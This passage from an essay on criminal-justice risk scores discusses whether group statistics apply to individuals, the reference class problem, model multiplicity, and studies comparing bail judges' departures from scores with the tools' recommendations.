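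Evidence that seems to be about one person often depends on generalisations. Geddes compares an eyewitness who says an Uber hit a pedestrian, and who is known to be right 80% of the time, with a statistic that 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. Courts are more willing to rely on the eyewitness, but the 80% reliability is itself a rate taken from other occasions. Geddes argues that if market share alone decided who paid, Uber would pay for its competitors' accidents, and those competitors would have less reason to drive safely. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently, but it does not show that either avoids generalising.

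Benjamin Eidelson, a legal scholar, accepts generalisation but still defends a duty to treat people as individuals. *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson, 2013) describes this duty as a form of respect for personal autonomy. His later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, says it requires taking due account of the choices by which people define themselves. If the 19-year-old has left a gang and enrolled at a college, a judge who ignores this and relies on his age would fail in that duty.

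A court could use a score and still meet this standard, or Cutts's simpler one of not ignoring relevant facts, provided that someone looked at the rest of the evidence and could act on it. Jorgensen thinks it is reckless to harm someone deliberately if one more fact could easily change our minds, and a group rate alone is usually that fragile. For example, the 40% for the woman who missed her last hearing because she was in hospital should fall as soon as the judge learns about the hospital. These are strong reasons for a hearing before anyone acts on a score, but they do not settle what a judge should do when the hearing turns up nothing new and the 40% is the best estimate available.

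### Refusing tools or refusing predictions

Banning risk scores would not stop courts from making predictions. If the law still requires judges to decide whether a defendant is likely to commit a crime on bail, they have to guess, and the 19-year-old will have a harder time challenging an unwritten guess. Geddes replies by citing the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish's remark that existing injustice is no reason to add more. This reply holds if the tool makes the injustice worse, but not if it replaces a more prejudiced guess with a less prejudiced one.

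Jorgensen accepts that tools might improve on unaided decisions, though she thinks this would be more because those decisions are bad than because the tools are good. Much would depend on how judges use the scores. She thinks the worst instruction would be the most natural one, that a high score is sufficient but not necessary for detention. A judge prejudiced against a defendant could still detain him despite a low score, and the tool's mistakes would put other people in jail as well.

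Anyone who consistently opposes group statistics therefore has to reduce the role of prediction in detention and punishment. At sentencing, courts would set the punishment for the crime and not add time for what the person might do later. Before trial, a court might detain people only for something they had done since their arrest, such as threatening a witness. The court would still be predicting, but Jorgensen and Duff could accept this because the defendant's own conduct was the reason. Jorgensen would also end cash bail as a general practice, whether or not a tool helps to set it. The typical bail is $10,000, and the median income of people who stay in jail because they can't pay is $15,109 a year.

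Removing prediction from sentencing would not necessarily reduce imprisonment. Slobogin's scheme, for example, uses predictions to release people who would stay in prison if their sentences depended only on what they deserved. An opponent of prediction who also wants fewer people in prison has to argue separately for shorter sentences.

Some people whom a court could have detained will also hurt someone. Kadish, whom Geddes quotes again, sees this risk as something we must accept to have a system in which a person's fate depends on choice. Victims bear most of the resulting harm, and they have not chosen it. If the state must justify its procedures to each person who bears their burdens, it is hard to see why it would not owe victims a justification too. Defenders of the view can answer that the state is more responsible for the people it jails than for the crimes it fails to prevent. That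 answer is convincing when the likely crime is another theft, but much less so when it is a killing and the evidence is strong.

A more modest reform would use scores only in defendants' favour, for example to release people with low scores. Jorgensen is wary of this too, because the people left in jail would mostly be poor, and the majority might lose interest in further reform once it no longer feared detention. She may be right about the politics, but it would be awkward to give a low-risk defendant this reason for keeping him in jail, especially under a theory that requires the state to justify its procedures to each individual.

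The burdens condition more readily allows help aimed at people with high scores. If a court texts the 19-year-old before each hearing because of his score, he bears the small nuisance and is also the one who avoids an arrest warrant. A weekly phone call is harder to defend on these grounds if missing one could send him to jail.

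## Whether a group rate says anything about one individual

All four answers to who should decide depend partly on whether the 40% rate is evidence about the woman in the 40% band. If it is not, officials, designers and authorities should all ignore it, and they would not need a moral theory to justify doing so.

Courts face the same problem whenever an expert witness has studied a group and the case is about one person. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, call the step from group to individual "G2i". They want courts to ask separately whether the general finding is sound and whether the case is an instance of it. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017), which summarises their article, gives the example of someone who blames benzene for their leukaemia and has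 to show both that benzene causes leukaemia and that it caused theirs. The evidence for the general claim can be excellent even when the cause of a single case is extremely hard to establish.

Courts are inconsistent about whether experts may draw conclusions about an individual case. They generally let a psychologist explain that stress can make eyewitnesses less accurate, but not say whether a particular eyewitness was wrong. Yet they let a firearms examiner say that the marks on a cartridge case came from one particular gun, which is impossible to establish, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience.

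Someone still has to decide when experts can't tell whether a group's average holds for a particular person. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. Adolescents are less mature than adults on average, but the justices doubted that even expert psychologists could identify the rare adolescent whose crime showed "irreparable corruption", so they protected the whole group. In *Miller v. Alabama*, the Court let judges decide case by case whether a juvenile who has killed should spend life in prison without parole, although no test can show how mature one person is. The Court responded to the same uncertainty with a fixed rule in one case and discretion in the other, so the uncertainty does not settle who should decide.

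With a risk score, the general question is whether about 40% of people in the band actually miss court, and researchers often do not test this sort of question. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a review of 50 studies, found that 41 reported only the AUC, which can be high even if a tool overestimates everyone's risk. The individual question is harder to define, because the hearing has not happened yet and an expert has nothing to diagnose.

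### Are the margins of error too wide?

In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke claimed that group rates are too imprecise to use for individuals. Imrey and Dawid (2015) describe and reject their argument in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. Hart and colleagues used data on 618 offenders whom the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide had sorted into nine bands. In the fifth band, 41 of 116 people, or 35%, committed another violent act. They gave a margin of error of 27% to 44% for the group, but 3% to 91% for any one person in it, and concluded that such results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals. Hart and Cooke later argued that tools with margins like these should struggle to pass the *Daubert* test for expert evidence.

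These margins are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for luck in who happened to be in the sample. If researchers drew many samples and worked out an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Hart and colleagues used a formula that Wilson published in 1927. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

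Suppose that 80 of the 200 people in the woman's band missed court. The formula gives (0.4096 ± 0.0686) / 1.0192, or about 33% to 47%. To get an interval for one person, Hart and colleagues kept the rate the same and set n to 1, which for this band gives (2.3208 ± 2.1474) / 4.8416, or about 4% to 92%.

| People in the sample | People who missed court | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 40% | 39% to 41% |
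| 200 | 80 | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 40% | 4% to 92% |

The last row assumes a 40% observed rate of missing court in a sample of one person. Imrey and Dawid call samples like this fictitious. One person either attends or does not, so the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%. The formula then gives an interval of 0% to 79% for someone who attends and 21% to 100% for someone who does not. Even these intervals can fall short of the intended 95% coverage. If the true rate is 20%, the interval contains it only when the person attends, which happens 80% of the time.

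A more basic mistake is to assume that reducing n to 1 turns an interval for the group into an interval for a person. The number n is the amount of data, and Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, says that reducing it to 1 throws away the information about the group. The interval of 4% to 92% is roughly what someone would know about the band from data on only one of its 200 members.

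The Royal Statistical Society's *Algorithms in the Justice System* (2018) attributes the error to confusing not knowing what will happen with not knowing how likely it is. Hart and colleagues had imagined a card player who wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. They put the chance of winning a single deal at 75%, with an interval from 12% to 99%. But a quarter of the deck is diamonds, so the chance is known to be exactly 75%, even though the player can't be sure of winning. Likewise, thousands of tosses of a bent coin can establish its chance of landing heads very precisely, but the next toss will still be uncertain.

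Mossman explains why a rate can be useful even when the outcome is uncertain. In his story, two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies. Each evening a relative draws pennies from the jars, and the sisters trade tickets that pay $1 if a penny came from the Denver mint. One sister names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it, so the first does best to name a price that matches the real chance. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, 19 pennies have come from Denver, so about 17 cents is a sensible price for a ticket on that jar.

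Mossman took the numbers for the pennies from data on the same offenders that Hart and colleagues had used. By Hart and colleagues' reasoning, the sisters would have no good grounds for preferring a price of 17 cents to one of 80 cents. But the sisters are deciding what to do without knowing the outcome, rather than trying to predict any particular penny. A court does the same when it chooses whether to send a defendant a text reminder. Mossman shares the objection to locking people up on the principles of rational betting, but he regards the objection as a moral or legal position that the width of an interval does not support.

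Hart and colleagues were right that small samples give poor estimates. The intervals for the nine bands overlapped so much that Hart and colleagues could find only three clearly different levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid found five in the same data by taking into account that the rates rise steadily from band to band. In a later study, Hart and Cooke built a tool from the records of 90 sex offenders, only 16 of whom had offended again or come under new investigation, so its rates were bound to be imprecise. The remedy is to collect more data. A court that receives a rate of 40% should ask how many people it came from, because a rate based on 20 people could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points or more.

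### Precise averages and uncertain people

A precise group rate can still mislead a judge. Starr shows this with an example about height in *Evidence-based sentencing and the scientific rationalization of discrimination*. In her simulation, a random sample of 400 people puts the average height of women between 64.5 and 65.3 inches with 95% confidence. But to be 95% confident about the height of the next woman you meet, you would need a range of 59.5 to 70.3 inches. Only 13.5% of the women in the sample were within the narrower range. A larger sample would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it would barely narrow the range for the next woman, because women differ in height.

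A forecast interval is rarely useful for an event that either happens or does not. Unless the rate is extremely high or low, all anyone can say with 95% confidence is that the event will happen or that it won't. Starr therefore does not suggest giving judges such an interval. She worries that a judge who is told a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending, with a confidence interval of 25% to 35%, may mistake a precise estimate of an average for a precise forecast about the defendant.

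It would also be wrong to think that everyone in the woman's band has a risk between 33% and 47%. Imrey and Dawid use an example with two people to show that ordinary follow-up data can't reveal how much risk varies within a band. Adapted to this band, imagine two courts:

- In one court, every person in the band has a 40% chance of missing the hearing.
- In the other, 40% of the people are certain to miss it and 60% are certain to attend.

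If researchers pick two people at random from either band, the chance that both miss court is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The chance that exactly one does is 48%, and that neither does, 36%. These figures are the same in both courts, so researchers who saw each person only once could not tell the courts apart, however many people they followed.

Watching the same people repeatedly would reveal the difference. Doctors can estimate an individual's risk of migraines or epileptic seizures this way. Imrey and Dawid point out that nobody could or should do this for serious violence, since it would mean releasing each person repeatedly to see how often they hurt someone. The method is more promising for missed hearings, because a defendant may have many hearings. If the woman attended nine of her last ten hearings, the judge has some evidence about her in particular, although her circumstances may have changed.

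Imrey and Dawid therefore call a figure like the 40% an individualised risk rather than her individual risk, meaning that it is the rate for people who share her recorded characteristics. They think the phrase "her risk" makes a fact about other people sound like a fact about her. "Of 200 people with records like hers, 80 missed court" is longer, but a judge is less likely to misunderstand it.

### One person, several groups

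The replies to Hart and colleagues show that a group rate can be a good guide to a decision, but they don't show which group to use. Suppose researchers know who in the woman's risk band has a stable address and who has a job. She has a stable address but no job.

| Comparison group | People | Missed court | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in her band | 200 | 80 | 40% | 33% to 47% |
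| People in the band with a stable address | 100 | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| People in the band without a job | 100 | 50 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| People in the band with a stable address and no job | 40 | 18 | 45% | 31% to 60% |

She belongs to all four groups, and the researchers counted correctly in each. This is the reference class problem: a person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the counts don't show which rate is hers. Location is another choice. Mossman notes that the same score can go with different reoffending rates in different places, as the top PSA scores did in New Mexico and Multnomah County.

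Her own past is another comparison group. If she missed one of her last ten hearings, her rate is 10%. The statistician Philip Dawid (2014) gives a similar example in *On Individual Risk*, about a student who is about to take a statistics exam. You could estimate his chance of failing from how often he fails other exams or from how often other students fail this one. Both estimates are reasonable, but they will usually differ, and neither uses everything you know. Mathematicians have worked out how to combine them in principle, but Dawid describes the method as highly non-trivial.

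The group that matches the woman most closely has a rate of 45%. Because close matches are rare, this rate comes from only 40 people and its interval runs from 31% to 60%. If the researchers also match her age, her children and her reason for missing the last hearing, she may be the only person left in the group.

The rates also don't necessarily settle down as the group is matched more closely to the person. Adding the woman's address lowers the rate from 40% to 30%, and then adding her lack of a job raises it to 45%. Dawid considers whether the rates would approach a "deep" risk if we knew everything about a person, but he sees no clear reason to expect this and little evidence for it. With complete knowledge, we might instead be certain whether she will attend.

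Whether any of these rates is the woman's own probability depends partly on what "probability" means. Some statisticians define it as the long-run rate in repeated trials under identical conditions. On that definition, the rate would be hers only if the other people matched her in every relevant respect, which is never quite true. Others define it as how strongly someone expects an event, given what that person knows. A court clerk who has seen only the woman's score has no reason to distinguish her from the other 199 people, so 40% can be the right figure for the clerk. It can still be the wrong figure for a judge who has also read that she was in hospital on the day of her last hearing, because the judge does have a reason to distinguish her.

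Dawid tries to narrow the choice with a stricter standard of calibration. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening is calibrated overall but ignores an obvious pattern. Dawid would require the forecasts to match the observed rate in every subgroup that the forecaster could identify from their information, such as the days after a dry day. He reports a mathematical result that if two forecasters have the same information and both meet this standard, their probabilities must become almost identical over a long series of cases.

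So there can be a correct probability, but only relative to a given set of facts, and the mathematics doesn't determine which facts to collect. Within this band, the correct figure for the woman is 30% if the tool adds only addresses and 45% if it adds both addresses and jobs.

### Equally accurate tools that disagree

Suppose one designer adds addresses to the tool for the woman's band, another adds jobs, and both do their work equally well.

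| People in the band | Number | Missed court | Score from the address tool | Score from the job tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable address and a job | 60 | 12 | 30% | 30% |
| Stable address, no job | 40 | 18 | 30% | 50% |
| A job, no stable address | 40 | 18 | 50% | 30% |
| Neither | 60 | 32 | 50% | 50% |

Each tool gives 100 people a 30% risk of missing court, and 30 of them miss it. It gives another 100 people a 50% risk, and 50 of them miss it. The tools are equally well calibrated, have the same AUC and make the same number of mistakes at any cut-off. But they give different scores to 80 of the 200 people, including the woman. A validation study that reported only overall accuracy would not reveal this.

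This is an example of model multiplicity, where several models predict about equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Greene and colleagues use a broader term, "predictive inconsistency", which also covers reasonable choices about what to predict, whose records to use and how to clean the data.

Designers make many of these choices. Greene and colleagues describe a Minnesota tool whose designers used the records of 11,375 men who left prison between 2003 and 2006. The designers considered over 100 predictors, kept eight, and defined reoffending as a new conviction within four years. Another competent team might have counted arrests, stopped after two years or kept different predictors. Greene and colleagues also cite research on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide in which 15% of people reoffended violently within three and a half years, 31% within six years and 43% within ten.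 The rate rises because a longer follow-up gives people more time to offend. But a judge who sees only "risk of violent reoffending" might not realise that a different follow-up period would have produced a very different number.

Some disagreements between tools are therefore less serious than they look. The two tools that disagreed in *State v. Gordon*, for instance, had different numbers of categories, so part of the difference may have been in the labels. Labels can't explain the disagreement between the address tool and the job tool, because both predict the same event for the same people in the same court.

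In this case, a tool that used both facts would settle the disagreement by giving all 80 people a score of 45%. But the court would need to have both facts on record, and another designer might then find a third fact that divides the group differently. Imrey and Dawid, who defend the statistics behind risk tools, accept that two tools can disagree about a person and that there may be no objective reason to prefer either.

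Greene and colleagues think that a good tool should usually put a person in the same risk category under any reasonable design. If the person's category varies too much between designs, they would consider not using the tool. A varied group of data scientists and legal experts would decide how much variation is too much. This requirement seems sensible when the score could lead to jail, but excessive when it could only lead to a text message.

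Both tools still have some value despite the disagreement, since each separates people who miss court 30% of the time from people who miss it 50% of the time. But if a court detains everyone at or above 45%, the woman goes to jail if it uses the job tool and goes home if it uses the address tool. Telling her only that her score was too high would leave out part of the explanation, which is that the designer chose to record jobs and not addresses.

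### Who chooses the comparison group

When designers choose what a tool records, they also choose which defendants it groups together. If they count missed hearings without regard to cause, a woman who missed two because she was in hospital is grouped with someone who missed two because he ran away. The designers may have good reasons, such as a lack of reliable medical data, but they have already made part of the judgment about which of her circumstances matter before any official sees her.

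A judge who takes the hospital stay into account is also choosing a comparison group, roughly people who missed a hearing for a medical reason and are now well. The designer can count what happened to the people in a group, while the judge usually has to guess. The guess may be very good, as with Meehl's broken leg, or the judge may put the woman in a group that seems relevant but misses court just as often as everyone else.

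The Wisconsin court warned that scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. This is true but incomplete, because the judge's own assessment also compares the defendant with other people, and the warning doesn't help the judge decide which comparison is better.

Mossman accepts that facts outside a tool can affect a person's risk. But because formulas usually outperform unaided judgement, he thinks anyone who wants to adjust an estimate has to show that such adjustments lead to better results. For the woman's hospital stay, that would mean finding out how often other people with the same explanation came to their next hearing.

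## Whether officials improve on the score when they depart from it

Mossman reasonably asks anyone who adjusts an estimate to show that adjusting it helps, but courts seldom have the records to do so. The older studies mostly compared clinicians' forecasts with those of formulas, and did not examine what happens when someone overrules a score. A few research teams have since studied judges who could overrule scores, and at first sight their findings conflict.

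### Why the mistakes are hard to count

If a judge jails the woman in the 40% band even though the decision table points to release, nobody will know whether she would have come to court. But when a judge releases someone against the table's advice and that person misses the hearing, the mistake appears in the court's records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the people an official chose to release.

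If researchers fill the gap by assuming that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score, they can mistake a judge's good use of a fact outside the tool for harshness. Of the 200 people in the woman's band, 80 would miss court if released. Suppose a judge releases the 100 who have somebody to bring them to the hearing, of whom 25 miss it, and jails the other 100, of whom 55 would have missed it. A researcher who applied the released group's rate to the jailed group would conclude that the judge had jailed 75 people needlessly, when the true number is 45.

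Officials may also depart from the score for reasons unrelated to prediction, as when a judge sends the woman home because of her children. Economists call such aims omitted payoffs, and some are less respectable than concern for children. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed, so better forecasting presumably does not explain the shift.

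Judges also differ in how many people they release. A strict judge will usually see fewer missed hearings than a lenient one, even if the strict judge is no better at predicting who will miss court. A fair test of forecasting therefore has to hold the number of releases fixed. In the table, everyone jails exactly 100 of the 1,000 invented defendants, 270 of whom would miss court if released.

| Who chooses the 100 people to jail | Jailed people who would have missed court | Released people who miss court | Rate among the 900 released |
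|---|---|---|---|
| The tool, by jailing the 60% band | 60 | 210 | 23.3% |
| A judge who knows something useful | 70 | 200 | 22.2% |
| A lottery | 27 | 243 | 27.0% |
| A judge who reacts to the wrong things | 20 | 250 | 27.8% |

The last judge does worse than choosing at random because the people jailed pose less risk, on average, than those released. One of the studies below suggests that many real judges may do the same.

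### New York's judges against a machine-learning model

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions in New York bail cases with those of a model the researchers had trained. The model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the team dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges, who received cases more or less at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and how those people behave indicates what the strict judge's extra prisoners would have done if released. The team had no such evidence about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so it tried several assumptions about them. Studying bail decisions also minimised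 the role of other aims, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

In the simulations, following the model would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no change in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant missing court.

The judges were most likely to wrongly release a high-risk person when the current charge was minor, and they tended to mistake low-risk people for dangerous ones when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of risk, rather than only the next-riskiest.

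The team then trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior, and this model did better than the judges. Such a model keeps a judge's usual habits and drops whatever varies from one hearing to the next. If dropping that variation improves the results, then the judges' reactions to things outside the record did harm on balance. In their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues describe the judges as responding to "noise" as if it were signal, and they report similar results from national data.

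This is strong evidence that bail judges forecast badly, but it is not evidence about departures from a score, because these judges never saw the model's predictions. It also doesn't follow that a court should hand every decision to the model. The economist Ashesh Rambachan, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether replacing all of their decisions was better depended on how one weighed the system's goals.

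### Sixty-two judges who could overrule the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a big mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a risk score and were free to overrule it. A simple points system gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for everyone with a 6 on new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else.

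The judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people whom the tool would have detained and held 12% of the people whom it would have released. The tool recommended release about five times as often as detention, so the two kinds of departure were roughly equal in number. Officers at the city's pretrial agency could also propose a departure, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases and nearly always proposed detention, which fits Slobogin's expectation that officials who fear blame will adjust upwards.

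Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, as in the table above. In symbols, they calculated

ΔM = M(judge) − M(tool)

where M is the share of released people who miss court or have a new arrest, and both terms refer to the same number of releases. A positive result means that the judge's departures let through more misconduct than the tool would have.

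The first term comes directly from court records. The second depends on how people whom the judge jailed but the tool would have released would have behaved if free. Without an estimate of that, the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the jailed people might all have behaved perfectly or all have got into trouble. The researchers narrowed this range by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For people at or below a given score, they plotted the misconduct rate in each judge's cases against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released all of them.

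On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they departed from it. Misconduct averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69% of the judges did worse than random selection would have. The other 10% did better than the tool. The journal version of the paper by Angelova and colleagues also reports the 90% and 10% findings.

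The 90% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. It changed little when the team counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, or when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. So the judges who did worse than the tool were probably not just focusing on the worst crimes. The judges who beat the tool also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct more equally, so it is unlikely that the others were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

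The comparison with a lottery is less certain. Of the defendants judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, against an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if judges had released everyone. The gap of 1.2 points is smaller than the estimate's margin of error, which is about 2 points. The 69% could plausibly be anything from about 41% to 97%. The claim that many of these judges chose no better than chance is therefore safer than the claim that they chose worse.

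The study is limited as evidence about discretion in general because it counts people who could not pay bail as detained. If a judge set a modest sum expecting the defendant to pay it, and the defendant could not, the study records a departure that the judge may not have intended. Financial conditions were common, applying to 37% of the people who were released.

The judges also generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video for less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked no questions. Supporters of official discretion say that officials learn relevant facts by listening to people, which these judges hardly did. The study is therefore a good test of how well judges use a written report, but it provides little evidence about how well they use a hearing.

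### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did well and judges who did badly overruled the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for people with similar recorded facts. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not predict which judges would do well, but a past career in the police predicted doing badly.

Judges' skill was fairly stable. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who did badly in the first half tended to do badly in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for chance. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, they could not grade individual judges reliably, so they divided them into two broad groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool. The stronger group contained the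 rest, possibly including some who did slightly worse than the tool. The weaker group allowed 3.5 points more misconduct than the tool would have, and the stronger group allowed 1.5 points less.

The difference lay in what they did with facts that the tool ignored:

- **Weak signals.** Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact said much about the risk.
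- **Strong signals.** Weaker judges were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, and people whose reports listed aggravating factors such as a threat to a victim. Both facts did predict misconduct.
- **Other people's crimes.** Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a very serious violent crime while on release. Over their next four shifts, weaker judges released 5.6 points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them. Stronger judges did not measurably change.
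- **Stated priorities.** In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, and stronger judges to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

Judges' reaction to other defendants' crimes is especially telling because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for it. The judge who saw the alarming case was usually not the one who had released that defendant.

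The stronger judges were also about 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order conditions about drugs or alcohol. Angelova and colleagues assume that judges can only predict misconduct. If treatment or supervision works, however, judges can also prevent it, and part of the stronger judges' advantage may come from choosing better conditions for people who pose the same risk. That would still be a good reason to value their discretion, but it would not show that they predict misconduct better than a tool.

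### Virginia: departures with other aims

Sentencing is harder to study because judges may legitimately consider more than risk. According to *Judging Risk*, a study of how judges use these tools, Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines. The state aimed to divert the lowest-risk drug and property offenders from prison, but judges could ignore the advice.

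Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores. But the judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives. The clearest example, from the abstract of the paper's 2019 version, is that judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. The reform did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

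That leniency should not be counted as a forecasting error, because judges may think young people less to blame for their crimes, as the US Supreme Court did in *Roper*. Many judges shorten sentences for youth, which a tool counts as adding to risk, and a judge may do so knowing that the young man is likely to reoffend.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that marital status, employment and race also predicted departures in Virginia. Marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. They think this may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. Facts that the researchers could not observe might explain part of the difference, but no accepted aim of sentencing would justify a longer sentence for race itself. The discretion that let judges be lenient with young defendants also allowed this disparity, which a court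 could not detect in any one case.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation to divert people from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The legislature, which wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, might have accepted that. But the simulation assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, the same assumption that failed in the example of the 200 defendants. If judges had been sending the riskier people at each score to prison, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation estimated.

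### The randomised trial in Dane County

A randomised trial avoids much of this guesswork. Imai and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first, to their knowledge, to test how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. In half the cases, chosen at random, the judge also received the PSA scores and a recommendation from the county's decision table.

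Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both for signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge for signature bond, PSA for cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge for cash bail, PSA for signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and PSA both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
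| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge departed from the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases (24%) where it was available. In 162 of those 232 cases, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation.

The trial can show whether the number of needless cash bails changed, but not which individuals would have behaved well without cash bail. Because cases were assigned scores at random, the two halves should contain about the same proportion of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each half, and 500 people receive signature bonds and behave well in the half without scores, compared with 520 in the half with scores. We can then infer that the half with scores had about 20 fewer needless cash bails, even without knowing the total in either half.

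Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors about missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests when the judge saw the PSA. In cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, they also found no sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at deciding when to reject it.

They then asked what would have happened if the PSA recommendation had decided every case. No group in the trial had its cases decided that way, so they could calculate only a range of possible answers, but the range was narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. For violent arrests, it would also have made more mistakes overall, and it had no clear advantage in avoiding misses.

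Whether to prefer the judge or the PSA alone depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The data favour the judge if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. When the comparison is with an arrest for a violent offence, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds the evidence is ambiguous. The team tried every ratio from 0.01 to 100, and the PSA alone was never clearly better.

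This is the best evidence in the judge's favour, but much of it may concern the county's table rather than the scores. In the half of cases without scores, the table called for cash bail in 36% and the judge imposed it in 25%. A table that recommends bail for more people will usually produce more needless bail, however well the scores rank them. If the county had set higher cut-offs, the PSA's recommendations might have compared well with the judge's decisions. If needless bail is a serious harm, the result shows that this judge was right to be more lenient than the table, but not that the judge was better than the scores at identifying the riskier defendants.

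The trial has other limits. Only one judge took part, according to Raji and Liu (2025) in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The data are interim and cover about 40% of enrolled cases. A mistake about cash bail is also not the same as a mistake about jail, since some people pay and go home.

### Why the findings differ

The three bail studies compared judges with different things.

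| Study | What the judges were up against | Same number of releases? | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | A machine-learning model they had never seen | Yes, for the crime figure | The model, in simulation |
| Angelova and colleagues | A simple points score they had seen | Yes | The score, against about 90% of judges |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | PSA scores plus a county's decision table | No | The judge, on needless cash bail |

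The sophistication of a tool does not seem to explain whether it beats judges. Angelova and colleagues built a model of the kind that Kleinberg's team used, and it reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points compared with the city's points score. The share of judges who did worse than the tool was 90% with the points score and 95% with the model. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model, the same facts about each person that go into the PSA, and its decisions would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's.

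It probably matters more whether the researchers held the number of releases fixed. When they did, they were comparing how well judges and tools rank defendants, and the tools did better than most judges. In Dane County, the comparison also depended on where the county had set its cut-off. A judge who ranks people less accurately than a tool can still make better decisions than the tool would with a badly chosen cut-off.

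Judges also vary in skill, so the one judge in the Dane County, Wisconsin, trial cannot represent them all. If skill there is distributed as it was in the mid-Atlantic city, a judge picked at random has about a one in ten chance of improving on a score by departing from it. The trial cannot show whether this judge could do so.

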